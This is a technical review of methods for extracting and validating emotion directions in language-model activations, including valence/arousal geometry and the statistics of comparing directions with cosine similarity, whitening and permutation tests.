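*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) improves on earlier test texts with 192 short scenes that each evoke one of eight emotions without using any word for it. Each scene is paired with a neutral version that has nearly the same people, objects and length. In one scene, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the man reviews the fund and its balance has grown by 4%. The set also includes 48 vivid descriptions without human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass, to check that a vector doesn't simply respond to rich narration.

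In Keeman's earlier experiment with 96 such scenes and six open models, classifiers trained on the activations separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly. Their accuracy at naming which of the eight emotions was present was 1–7% lower than on texts that contained emotion words, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

The pairs rule out detection of the emotion's name, but they don't remove all differences in vocabulary. VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a word list, also distinguished the emotional scenes from the neutral ones, because scenes about loss contain words like "died" and "wrong". Keeman counts Anthropic's stories among the datasets that name their emotions, but this looks like a mistake. The writing instructions banned the emotion word, and Hollowell found it in none of the 300 regenerated stories he checked.

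### Changing one number or adding "not"

Besides the Tylenol experiment in the opening section, Sofroniew and colleagues compared two versions of a message from a user who feels great and wants more of the drug, one with 1,000 mg taken and one with 8,000 mg. At the digit that differs, the "terrified" reading showed no systematic difference in the early layers. In later layers the reading was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was largest at the colon before the reply. The danger comes from the combination of the number and the drug, so a vector that responded mostly to individual words would not be expected to show this pattern.

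Hong ran six templates of this kind and tracked four emotions in each. Of the 24 trends, 19 went in the expected direction, compared with about 12 by chance. The trends aren't independent, since "afraid" tends to rise when "calm" falls. Hong also counted 20 trends as strong (a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value), so at least one strong trend went the wrong way.

These readings also can't be the cosine similarities Hong reports them as, because they range from about −1.5 to 2 and cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. The calculation probably didn't divide by the activation's length. This omission doesn't change which emotion scores highest on a given prompt, so the 9 out of 12 stands. It could affect the trends, because the activation's length may change with the number in the prompt.

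A vector whose activation rises with any larger number would also pass the Tylenol test. To rule this out, some templates use quantities for which a larger number is good news, such as the months of savings somebody has left.

Negation tests whether a vector responds to a word or to the statement containing it. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In the early layers, the readings on the emotion word were similarly positive for both. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. A vector can therefore respond to the word in early layers and to the statement in late ones, so the result of a reading test holds only for the layer tested.

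Text well before a token can also affect the reading at that token. The researchers wrote two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed only in whether the marriage had been going "really hard" or "really good" lately. On the identical sentences about the party, the "happy" reading differed little between the two messages in early layers and substantially in late ones. The reading can also depend on whom the sentence is about, which involves attention heads.

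### Projecting onto the output vocabulary

The last of the five tests needs no text. Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by a concept direction u shows how much the direction would raise or lower each token's score if it went straight to the output. Researchers call this the logit lens. For "afraid", Sofroniew and colleagues found "panic", "terror" and the fragments "trem" and "paran" among the top five tokens. For "desperate", the top five included "urgent" and "bankrupt". The stories didn't contain the emotion word, so the vectors can't have picked it up directly from the input.

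Hong checked whether each emotion's own word was among its 20 highest-scoring tokens, and found that it was for 57 of the 171 emotions. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so random directions would be expected to produce fewer than one match. An earlier version of the check found only 9 because it searched for "excited" while the list contained " excited" with a leading space, which is a different token.

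Applying the model's final normalization to the vector before the unembedding can also ruin the test. When Hollowell tried this on Gemma, "guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", and word fragments replaced several good matches. Gemma's final normalization multiplies some dimensions by as much as 82. An ordinary activation has a large baseline that limits the effect of such factors, but a difference of two means doesn't. Without the normalization, the lists were mostly sensible, though they were noisier than Claude's and included many foreign words.

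A direction that passes the other tests can still fail this one. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined features in a Llama model, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as sums of a few learned directions. Under the logit lens, the features that responded most strongly to texts about boredom, excitement and confusion promoted other words: "wait" and "patience" for boredom, "festival" and "camping" for excitement, and "street" and "sidewalk" for confusion. The researchers had mistaken features for settings for features for emotions. Story-based vectors could have the same problem, because an emotion and the places where writers put it occur together in almost any collection of stories.

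The logit lens shows the output tokens a direction would promote, not necessarily the inputs it responds to. It also works poorly at some depths. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up on six versions of Gemma 2, reports that the typical emotion's own word ranked in the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens from the first layer onwards in the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the 27-billion-parameter models, it reached the top 10,000 only from layer 23 of 46. Before that layer, a poor list of tokens isn't evidence that the vector is bad.

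### Valence and arousal

The tests so far cover one vector at a time. Researchers also check whether the whole set of vectors is arranged the way people arrange emotions. Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated a person feels). Rage and panic are high in arousal, and sadness is low.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors to find the directions along which they differ most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and ran from serene, reflective states to angry or playful ones. The researchers compared each emotion's position on these components with human ratings that Russell and Mehrabian collected in 1977. For the 45 words on both lists, the first component correlated with valence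 at r = 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at r = 0.66.

If positions and ratings were unrelated, the correlation over n words would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). With 45 words that is 0.15, and a correlation larger than 0.29 in either direction would occur about one time in 20. Arousal falls on the second or third component depending on the layer, so a researcher might pick the best of three components. Always doing so would produce a correlation above about 0.35 equally often. Both reported correlations are far beyond these values.

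With 45 words, however, the correlations are imprecise. On base Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell's vectors gave 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. He shuffled the ratings 5,000 times, and no shuffle reached either value. Resampling the 45 words gave 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's 0.81 and 0.66 lie inside these intervals, so we can't conclude that the two models differ.

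Shuffled ratings are also an easy baseline to beat. They represent the null hypothesis that the axis is unrelated to pleasantness, which few people would have believed of vectors made from happy and sad stories. Sofroniew and colleagues present the geometry as a sanity check and say it isn't particularly surprising. They expect that a simple text-embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words, might give a similar result.

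### How much is already in the word embeddings

Hollowell tested that expectation using token embeddings, the fixed vectors a transformer looks up for each token before its layers run. He took the same 205,200 stories, looked up the embedding of every token from the 50th onwards, and then averaged, subtracted the overall mean and cleaned up exactly as before. This procedure uses none of the model's layers and ignores word order, so it treats "not afraid" and "afraid not" the same.

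| Measure on Gemma 2 27B | Embeddings only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance on the leading component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the next component | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Much of the structure is already in the embeddings. The pairwise similarities between emotions in the embeddings match those at layer 31 about as closely (0.88) as the similarities in any of the first dozen layers do (0.89 on average). In the follow-up, the embeddings alone gave valence correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 in all six Gemma 2 models.

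A human-like geometry is therefore mainly evidence that the concept is present in the texts. Stories about being afraid and being scared use similar words, while pleasant and unpleasant stories use different ones, so averaging anything that reflects word meaning will reproduce the arrangement. Human language has this structure independently of transformers. Hollowell cites 2016 work that found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of static word embeddings, and 1950s ratings studies in which evaluation was the main dimension of meaning.

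Very little text is enough to find a valence axis. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) used about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine emotions, averaged a frozen model's activations for each emotion, and took the leading component of the nine averages. This component corresponded to valence, though nobody had labelled any text as positive or negative. The paper's explanation is that valence dominates the variation among emotional texts.

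The difference between the table's two columns is what the layers add. For arousal, this difference is large. The embeddings' correlation of 0.18 is within the range expected by chance, as were the values of 0.12 to 0.18 in the follow-up's six models, so the layers have to build this axis. For valence, the gain is less certain. By squared correlation, the embeddings account for about 23% of the variation in the ratings and layer 31 for about 52%. With only 45 words, a rough test that treats the two correlations as independent puts the gap at 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold. That test is too strict because both columns use the same words and ratings. Resampling the words for both columns together would settle whether the gap is significant.

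So evidence that a model has learned something about emotion beyond the vocabulary of emotional texts should include the embedding baseline, which takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. The same comparison works for a single vector. If the "afraid" vector from the embeddings separates frightening from calm texts as well as the one from layer 31, the layers haven't improved the separation. The embeddings should fail on the Tylenol prompts, because averaging embeddings can't combine the number with the drug.

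### Arousal depends on the words and the stories

Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, despite its correlation of 0.67, because he required an axis to be stable across sets of emotions and across layers, and arousal was neither. When he repeated the analysis with random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three subsets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The correlation also changed sign between layers. It was −0.28 at layer 10, +0.44 at layer 16 and −0.38 at layer 25, and it stayed positive only from layer 27 on.

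Part of this has a mathematical explanation. In Gemma, the second component has 13.4% of the variance and the third has 11.6%. If two components had exactly equal variance, any rotation of the pair would describe the data equally well. When the shares are nearly equal, a slightly different word list or a neighbouring layer can rotate the axes a long way. This doesn't explain everything, because up to layer 26 arousal lined up best with either the leading component or the third. From about that layer on, arousal lies mostly in the plane of the second and third components. At layer 26, the absolute correlation between arousal and the second component was only 0.41, but the best combination of the two components reached 0.71. Reporting that combination, fitted on some emotions and tested on others, would be more robust than expecting arousal to match a particular component.

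Researchers who want to compare geometry across studies should therefore also use the same emotion words. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) uses a fixed list of 21 emotions for all twelve models it compares for this reason. With 21 words, though, chance correlations between components and human ratings would have a standard deviation of 0.22.

The stories matter even more. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then extracted vectors from each model using both sets of stories. They used a larger modern set of human ratings. The table compares their correlations with those for Claude and with Hollowell's.

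| Model whose activations were read | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Five other Gemma 2 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.58 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
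| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence is strong in every case. Arousal is at least about twice as high with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's, whichever model processes them. Apertus does worse on its own stories than on Gemma's, so the difference can't be explained by each model doing best on its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of excitement, but they haven't analysed the texts to check.

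Their four rows also benefit from selection, because each value is the best over some 30 or 40 layers, whereas Claude's and Hollowell's come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In Apertus, the valence correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose steeply. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked before the middle, and with the Apertus stories it then dropped almost to zero and recovered only to about 0.2 in the last layers. Someone who checked that model only at the two-thirds point could have concluded that it has hardly any valence axis. The similarities among the 171 vectors stayed fairly stable through the drop, so the model probably still represented valence, but no longer along the leading component.

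Instruction tuning changed the correlations less. In Hollowell's follow-up, each instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model had a slightly higher valence correlation and a lower arousal correlation than its base version, and all these differences were within the margins he had set beforehand. The smallest tuned model had the lowest arousal correlation, 0.36.

### Whether the readings add anything to the model's own answer

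A direction can pass every reading test and still be of little use for measuring if asking the model would give the same information. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) tested this with sentiment in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, using two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They extracted directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions, a collection of online comments written and labelled by people.

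The clean-up mattered much more in these two models than in Claude. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the emotion has a higher reading than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Averaged over all layers and emotions, the directions' AUROC on new comments rose from about 0.61 before the clean-up to 0.89 after it in both models. At the layers used later, a single component accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral text, which is why removing it had such a large effect.

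A classifier trained to label tweets as positive or negative using only the eight readings reached 88.7% in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one. Random directions gave 53% and 54%, so the emotion directions carry information about sentiment. A classifier given the entire activation did better, at 91.7% and 93.5%.

Then they compared the readings with the model's own answers. They asked the model about each text's sentiment and computed the sentiment margin, the log-probability of "positive" as the first word of its answer minus that of "negative". They trained one classifier on this margin alone as a baseline, another on the margin plus the eight readings, and 50 more on the margin plus readings along random directions. They trained on either film-review sentences or tweets, then applied the classifiers, unchanged, to 20,000 Amazon reviews.

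| Training texts | Model size | Margin only | Margin and emotion readings | Margin and random readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.5 billion | 92.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| Film reviews | 3 billion | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Tweets | 0.5 billion | 92.1% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Tweets | 3 billion | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.7% |

The emotion readings raised the small model's accuracy by 1.6 and 0.5 percentage points. For the larger model, they made no difference in one case and slightly lowered accuracy in the other. On tweets like those in the training set, they had raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one, so most of the benefit was specific to that kind of text.

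The larger model labelled 81.0% of the film-review sentences correctly on its own. A classifier using the margin and the emotion readings raised this to 91.4%, which would have made the readings look more useful if a classifier using only the margin had not reached 91.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning where to put the cut-off between positive and negative.

The directions may still follow emotion. If the model's answer already reflects what they carry, adding them can't help much, and that would be a good sign for the directions. Positive versus negative is also the easiest distinction for emotion vectors to make, and the embeddings already partly capture it. A harder test for "afraid" would ask the model which emotion is present in Keeman's scenes and check whether the reading corrects any answers that confuse fear with anger or grief.

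## Measuring how similar two directions are

Researchers also compare directions with one another, for example to check whether two extraction methods found the same vector, or whether a model represents joy and sadness as opposites. Nearly all of them use cosine similarity. The value to expect from unrelated vectors depends on where the vectors came from, and often it isn't zero.

### The dot product and the cosine

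The dot product u·v = Σ u_i v_i is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|), where |u| = √(u·u)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling either vector changes the dot product but not the cosine. Residual vectors in transformers grow longer with depth, so *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) compares angles instead of distances.

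The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. A cosine of 0.1 therefore means a share of 1%, and a cosine of 0.5 means 25%. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, gives 10% for a cosine of 0.1, which is an easy mistake to make.

### What random directions look like

The cosine t between two directions drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional space has a density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. To derive the standard deviation, we can rotate the space so that one of the two unit vectors lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*,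 prove the equivalent result for angles and show that the distribution approaches a normal one as d grows.

Researchers rarely compare only one pair, though. The 171 emotion vectors form 171 × 170 / 2 = 14,535 pairs. A normal variable lands more than 4 standard deviations from its mean about once in 16,000 draws, so even if all the vectors are random, the most extreme of the 14,535 cosines should be about 4 standard deviations from zero.

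| Dimensions | Standard deviation | 95% of random pairs lie within | Typical largest absolute cosine among 171 random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (a head space in Llama 2 7B) | 0.088 | ±0.17 | 0.35 |
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.036 | ±0.07 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.016 | ±0.03 | 0.063 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the largest pairwise value exceeds 0.07 in about one in ten sets of 171 vectors. A set of a thousand vectors has 34 times as many pairs, but its typical maximum is still only about 0.075. These figures treat the pairs as independent, although each of the 171 vectors appears in 170 of them. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) shows that the angles between a fixed number of random vectors become independent as the dimension grows, so the approximation is good in high dimensions.

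The same cosine can mean different things in different spaces. In the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, a cosine of 0.3 would be 19 standard deviations from zero. In one of the model's head spaces, someone comparing the directions for all 171 emotions should expect to find a pair that similar by chance.

### Why activations don't behave like random vectors

All these numbers assume that every direction is equally likely, but activations are far from uniformly distributed. The first reason is that they share a large mean. Luisto computed the cosines between the input embeddings of all pairs of tokens in 13 models. They averaged 0.27 in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of 0.054, and 0.44 in one version of BERT. The cosine between two arbitrary GPT-2 small tokens is therefore typically more than 7 of the random baseline's standard deviations above zero, regardless of what the tokens mean.

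*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to measure how strong the shared mean is. One is the average cosine over many randomly paired activations. The other is the length of the mean activation divided by the mean length of the activations. Both are near 0 when activations spread evenly and near 1 when they all point the same way. If the activations have similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of the ratio, so at a ratio of 0.5, random pairs have an average cosine of about 0.25. Unembedding vectors have the same problem. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that a model's unembedding vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean, which implies an average cosine of at least 0.27 between pairs.

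Averaging over tokens inflates the cosine further. Suppose each token's activation is the sum of a shared vector with squared length 1 and a token-specific part with squared length 3 in a random direction. Two tokens from unrelated texts have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging 30 tokens from each text mostly cancels the token-specific parts, reducing their squared length to 0.1, so the expected cosine rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, even though the texts are no more alike. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves that this rise with length happens whatever the texts are about, as long as the activations share a mean. Story-based emotion vectors average over hundreds of tokens and then over 1,200 stories, so the averages for "afraid" and "joyful" should have a cosine close to 1 before a mean is subtracted.

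Subtracting one average from another removes whatever they share. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate both text and images. They extracted vectors for concepts such as emotion and age, first from pairs of sentences and then from pairs of images. The models' text and image activations lie in clearly separate regions, but for many concepts the text vector and the image vector pointed in similar directions. The more similar the two vectors were, the better a vector from one medium steered output in the other.

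Even without the shared mean, activations vary much more along some directions than along others. A common measure of how many directions they really use is the participation ratio. If λ_1, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, then

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The participation ratio (PR) of four equal variances is 4. For variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 144/84, or about 1.7, because one component dominates. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several models of the same shape as GPT-2 small, with d = 768. Their PR fell to about 10 in the middle layers and was 70 or more at the last layer.

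The participation ratio can replace d in the formula for chance. For two vectors drawn from a distribution with mean zero and these variances, the squared dot product averages Σ λ_i² and the product of the squared lengths averages (Σ λ_i)². The squared cosine is therefore about 1/PR on average, and the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√PR. For Oskin's models, this standard deviation is roughly 0.32 in the middle layers and 0.12 at the end, compared with 0.036 from the isotropic formula.

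The larger number is the right one for difference-in-means vectors that contain only noise. If you split a set of texts into two groups at random, the difference between the group means has the same covariance as the activations, scaled down. Two such noise vectors from a middle layer would often have a cosine of 0.3, which is more than 8 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic baseline. Using random directions with the data's covariance as the baseline avoids this problem.

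*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured participation ratios of selected subspaces in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that they didn't rise with model width. If this also holds for the activations behind concept vectors, the 1/√d baseline becomes more misleading as models grow, because it keeps shrinking while the real spread of cosine similarities stays the same. The number of texts also limits the participation ratio. Activations from n texts have at most n − 1 nonzero variances, so a participation ratio of 40 from 50 texts may mostly reflect the number of texts.

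Comparing directions from different layers also requires care. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a layer's contribution to the residual stream often has a negative cosine with the previous layer's contribution, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. Computing "afraid" from the separate contributions of two neighbouring layers could give opposing vectors for this reason alone.

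### Centring makes vectors look opposed

The obvious remedy for a shared mean is to subtract it, which the emotion-vector recipe does by subtracting the average over all emotions. But this also changes what chance looks like. Let c_1, …, c_n be the vectors after subtraction. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = |Σ c_i|² = Σ |c_i|² + Σ_{i≠j} c_i·c_j

If every c_i has length L, the first sum is nL². The second sum has n(n − 1) terms, so its terms must average −L²/(n − 1). Dividing by L² gives the average cosine:

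average cosine = −1/(n − 1)

The mean of the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from each vector turns the first into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and every pair then has a cosine of −0.5. Random vectors in high dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so centring n of them gives every pair a cosine close to −1/(n − 1). This is −0.2 for six emotions and −0.006 for 171. For two emotions it is −1 whatever the model has learned, so centring "happy" and "sad" on their joint mean always makes them exact opposites.

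A study of six emotions in 4,096 dimensions might find a cosine of −0.25 between joy and sadness. This is 16 standard deviations from zero, the centre of an isotropic baseline, but only about 3 from the correct centre of −0.2. If the activations use only 70 effective dimensions, the difference of 0.05 is well within the noise.

With 171 emotions the artefact is small on average, but it can be large for individual pairs, because the cosines between one emotion and the other 170 must still sum to about −1. Suppose half the emotions are pleasant and half unpleasant, and the average cosine within each half is 0.3. The average cosine across the halves must then be about −0.31. So "afraid" and "calm" can look opposed merely because "afraid" resembles the other unpleasant emotions. Negative cosines of this kind are evidence that emotions cluster, but they aren't additional evidence that the model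 represents the two groups as opposites.

Subtracting the neutral mean from every emotion vector doesn't solve the problem, because it can push the cosines up instead. If v_1, v_2 and the neutral mean v_0 are perpendicular unit vectors, then (v_1 − v_0)·(v_2 − v_0) = 1 and both differences have length √2, so their cosine is 0.5 even though they share only the subtracted vector. In practice, the neutral mean usually contains a large component that the emotions share, and then subtracting it helps more than it hurts. The safest comparison is with vectors computed the same way after randomly reassigning the emotion labels, since these contain the artefact too.

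### Whitening and its costs

Subtracting the mean doesn't change the unequal variances. Whitening does, by rescaling the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, it replaces a direction u with Σ^(−1/2) u. The cosine then becomes

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Suppose the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, because the first axis dominates both. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. This reveals a real distinction if the concepts differ along the second axis, but if that axis contains only noise, whitening has given the noise as much weight as the signal.

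Whitening also needs a lot of data. With 200 texts and 4,096 dimensions, Σ has no inverse, because the activations don't vary along most directions. Researchers then add a small constant to all variances, and the result can depend on that constant.

Whitening a set of vectors with their own covariance can erase all differences in how similar they are to each other. Suppose we whiten 171 centred emotion vectors in 4,096 dimensions this way, using only the 170 directions along which they vary. Every pair then has a cosine of exactly −1/170, so "afraid" is as similar to "terrified" as it is to "blissful". The same would happen to any other 171 centred vectors whose only linear relation is that they sum to zero. The covariance therefore has to come from other data, such as ordinary text.

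### The causal inner product

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is now the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the model's vocabulary. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, one can change a word from masculine to feminine without changing its language, and the other way round. Under the causal inner product, the directions for causally separable concepts should be perpendicular, which the ordinary dot product doesn't guarantee.

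The formula uᵀΣ⁻¹v applies to directions in unembedding space, such as the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". For concept directions from the residual stream, the inner product is uᵀΣv. The formulas differ because a token's logit is the dot product of the final activation and the token's unembedding vector. If whitening multiplies the unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2), it has to multiply the activations by Σ^(1/2) to keep the logits the same. Using the wrong formula gives the most weight to the directions that should have the least.

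*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the later version for hierarchies of concepts works only for concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary. That excludes "Babe Ruth", for instance, and any emotion word that the model splits into several tokens. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the definition assumes each pair of words expresses only one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards.

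### Right angles from arbitrary words

Park and colleagues extended the framework to hierarchies in another 2024 paper. They predicted that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that sibling categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). The whitened unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma matched both predictions.

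Golechha and Schoots then ran the same analysis on emotions grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and on categories of randomly chosen, unrelated words. They found right angles and simplices in both. This suggested that the results came from the high dimension and the whitening and had little to do with meaning. Golechha and colleagues make the same argument at greater length.

Park and colleagues replied that the emotion plot had left out the vector for joy. When they estimated it, sadness and joy had a cosine of 0.22, and sadness had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference between sadness and joy, far from a right angle. They also agreed that their original experiments lacked baselines, and added some. In one, they still found right angles after shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words, so that a parent category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "France" and its child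 category only "dog" and "sandwich".

To see why in a simplified case, suppose the whitened word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its words. Let p be the vector of a parent category with 100 words, and c the vector of a child category with 10 of those words. Each of the 10 shared words contributes 1/100 × 1/10 to p·c, so p·c = 0.01. The squared length p·p is 100 × (1/100)², which is also 0.01. So p·(c − p) = 0, which means the parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. This holds for any words, because the child's words are also in the parent.

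Park and colleagues therefore estimated the vectors from separate parts of the data. In the simplified case, a child with 10 words that aren't in the parent's sample has p·c = 0, and the cosine between p and c − p becomes −0.3. This matches their results, in which the real categories kept their right angles and the shuffled ones lost them. That is decent evidence that real hierarchies have some structure that arbitrary word sets lack. The claim about simplices is harder to defend, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. To be informative, it would have to be about something else, such as how tightly the words cluster around the corners.

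The right angles may also have a simpler source than the one Park and colleagues proposed. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts, from co-occurrence statistics alone, that the principal components of word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. It finds this pattern in word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, and in large language models. On this account, the geometry does reflect a hierarchy of concepts, but the concept directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular.

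### Where concept directions lie in the variance spectrum

The causal inner product weights high-variance and low-variance directions very differently, so it matters which of them concept directions lie along. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, examined this in 17 base models. They took 27 concepts from lists of word pairs, covering verb forms, grammar, meaning and translation, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each from final-layer activations. They then sorted the principal directions of the unembedding vectors from highest to lowest variance and measured how much of each concept direction's squared length lay along them.

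The main statistic is the Gini deviation. It is zero if a direction's squared length is distributed in proportion to the variance, and negative if more of it lies in the low-variance directions. It averaged −0.28 across the 17 models and was negative in all of them (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁹).

Zero is the wrong baseline here, however, because random directions also have negative values, from −0.16 to −0.28 depending on the model. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly, so only a tenth of it falls in the tenth of directions with the most variance. Those directions hold between 26% and about 52% of the variance in the models where Acharya and colleagues report the share. Concept directions were further into the low-variance end than random ones in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.08 on average. A count of 13 or more would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time if the models were independent, but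 models from the same family aren't. The effect is probably real but much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, because subtracting paired activations could by itself cancel high-variance components. They got values between −0.17 and −0.28, again in the range of random directions. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, they report −0.185 for the probes and −0.175 for random directions. These results give little support to the claim that concept directions are special.

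Directions built from the vocabulary gave the opposite result. Acharya and colleagues took the difference between the unembedding vectors in each word pair and compared these differences with those from 1,000 random token pairs in each of four models. The random pairs averaged about −0.10 and the concept pairs about +0.07 (p < 10⁻⁴). A single direction compared with 1,000 draws can't have a p-value below about 0.001, so the reported p-value presumably describes the 27 concepts as a group. This is better evidence than the result for activations, because the random pairs come from the same vocabulary and share most of its peculiarities.

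Park and colleagues' theory makes the opposite signs less surprising. In it, the activation direction for a concept is Σ⁻¹ times its unembedding direction, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance components.

*Concepts Whisper* also tested whether the causal inner product is useful in practice by transferring concept directions between languages with and without whitening. It repeated the test with fake covariance matrices that had the true variances but random directions. Whitening with the real matrix beat no whitening in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fake ones did so in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). So for this task neither kind of whitening helped noticeably, and the particular directions of Σ made no difference. All of this concerns single words, mostly of one token, and nobody has shown that it carries over to directions computed from stories.

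### Comparing whole sets of directions

Cosine similarity is not meaningful between directions from two different models because the models' axes don't correspond, even if the models differ only in the random seed of their training. When Oskin aligned two such models by their output vocabularies, their concepts still lay in coordinate frames about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated frames would be.

The usual way to compare directions from two models is to compare the relationships within each set. For n emotions, one computes the n × n matrix of cosines in each model, takes the entries above the diagonal and correlates the two lists. The correlation is high if pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Rotating all of a model's vectors together doesn't change it, so the two models' axes don't need to match. The same method can compare two layers of one model, or a model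 with human similarity ratings.

Researchers use a permutation test to check whether the correlation could be due to chance. The test has to shuffle the emotions rather than the individual cosines, because the cosines aren't independent. With 171 emotions, each list has 14,535 cosines, and each emotion affects 170 of them. If the vector for "bored" is noisy, for example, all of its cosines are closer to zero. Shuffling the emotions means applying the same random reordering to the rows and columns of one matrix, then recomputing the correlation. This keeps each emotion's cosines together but matches them to a random emotion.

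Shuffling the individual cells breaks up these groups and makes the chance distribution look much narrower than it is. In an extreme case, each cosine is the sum of two numbers, one per emotion, that measure how "typical" the emotion is in that model. If the two models' typicality numbers are unrelated, the correlation between the matrices varies about as much as the correlation between two unrelated lists of 171 numbers, with a standard deviation of 1/√170, or 0.077. Shuffling cells would give 1/√14,535, or 0.008, so a correlation of 0.08 would look almost 10 standard deviations from zero when it is really about 1.

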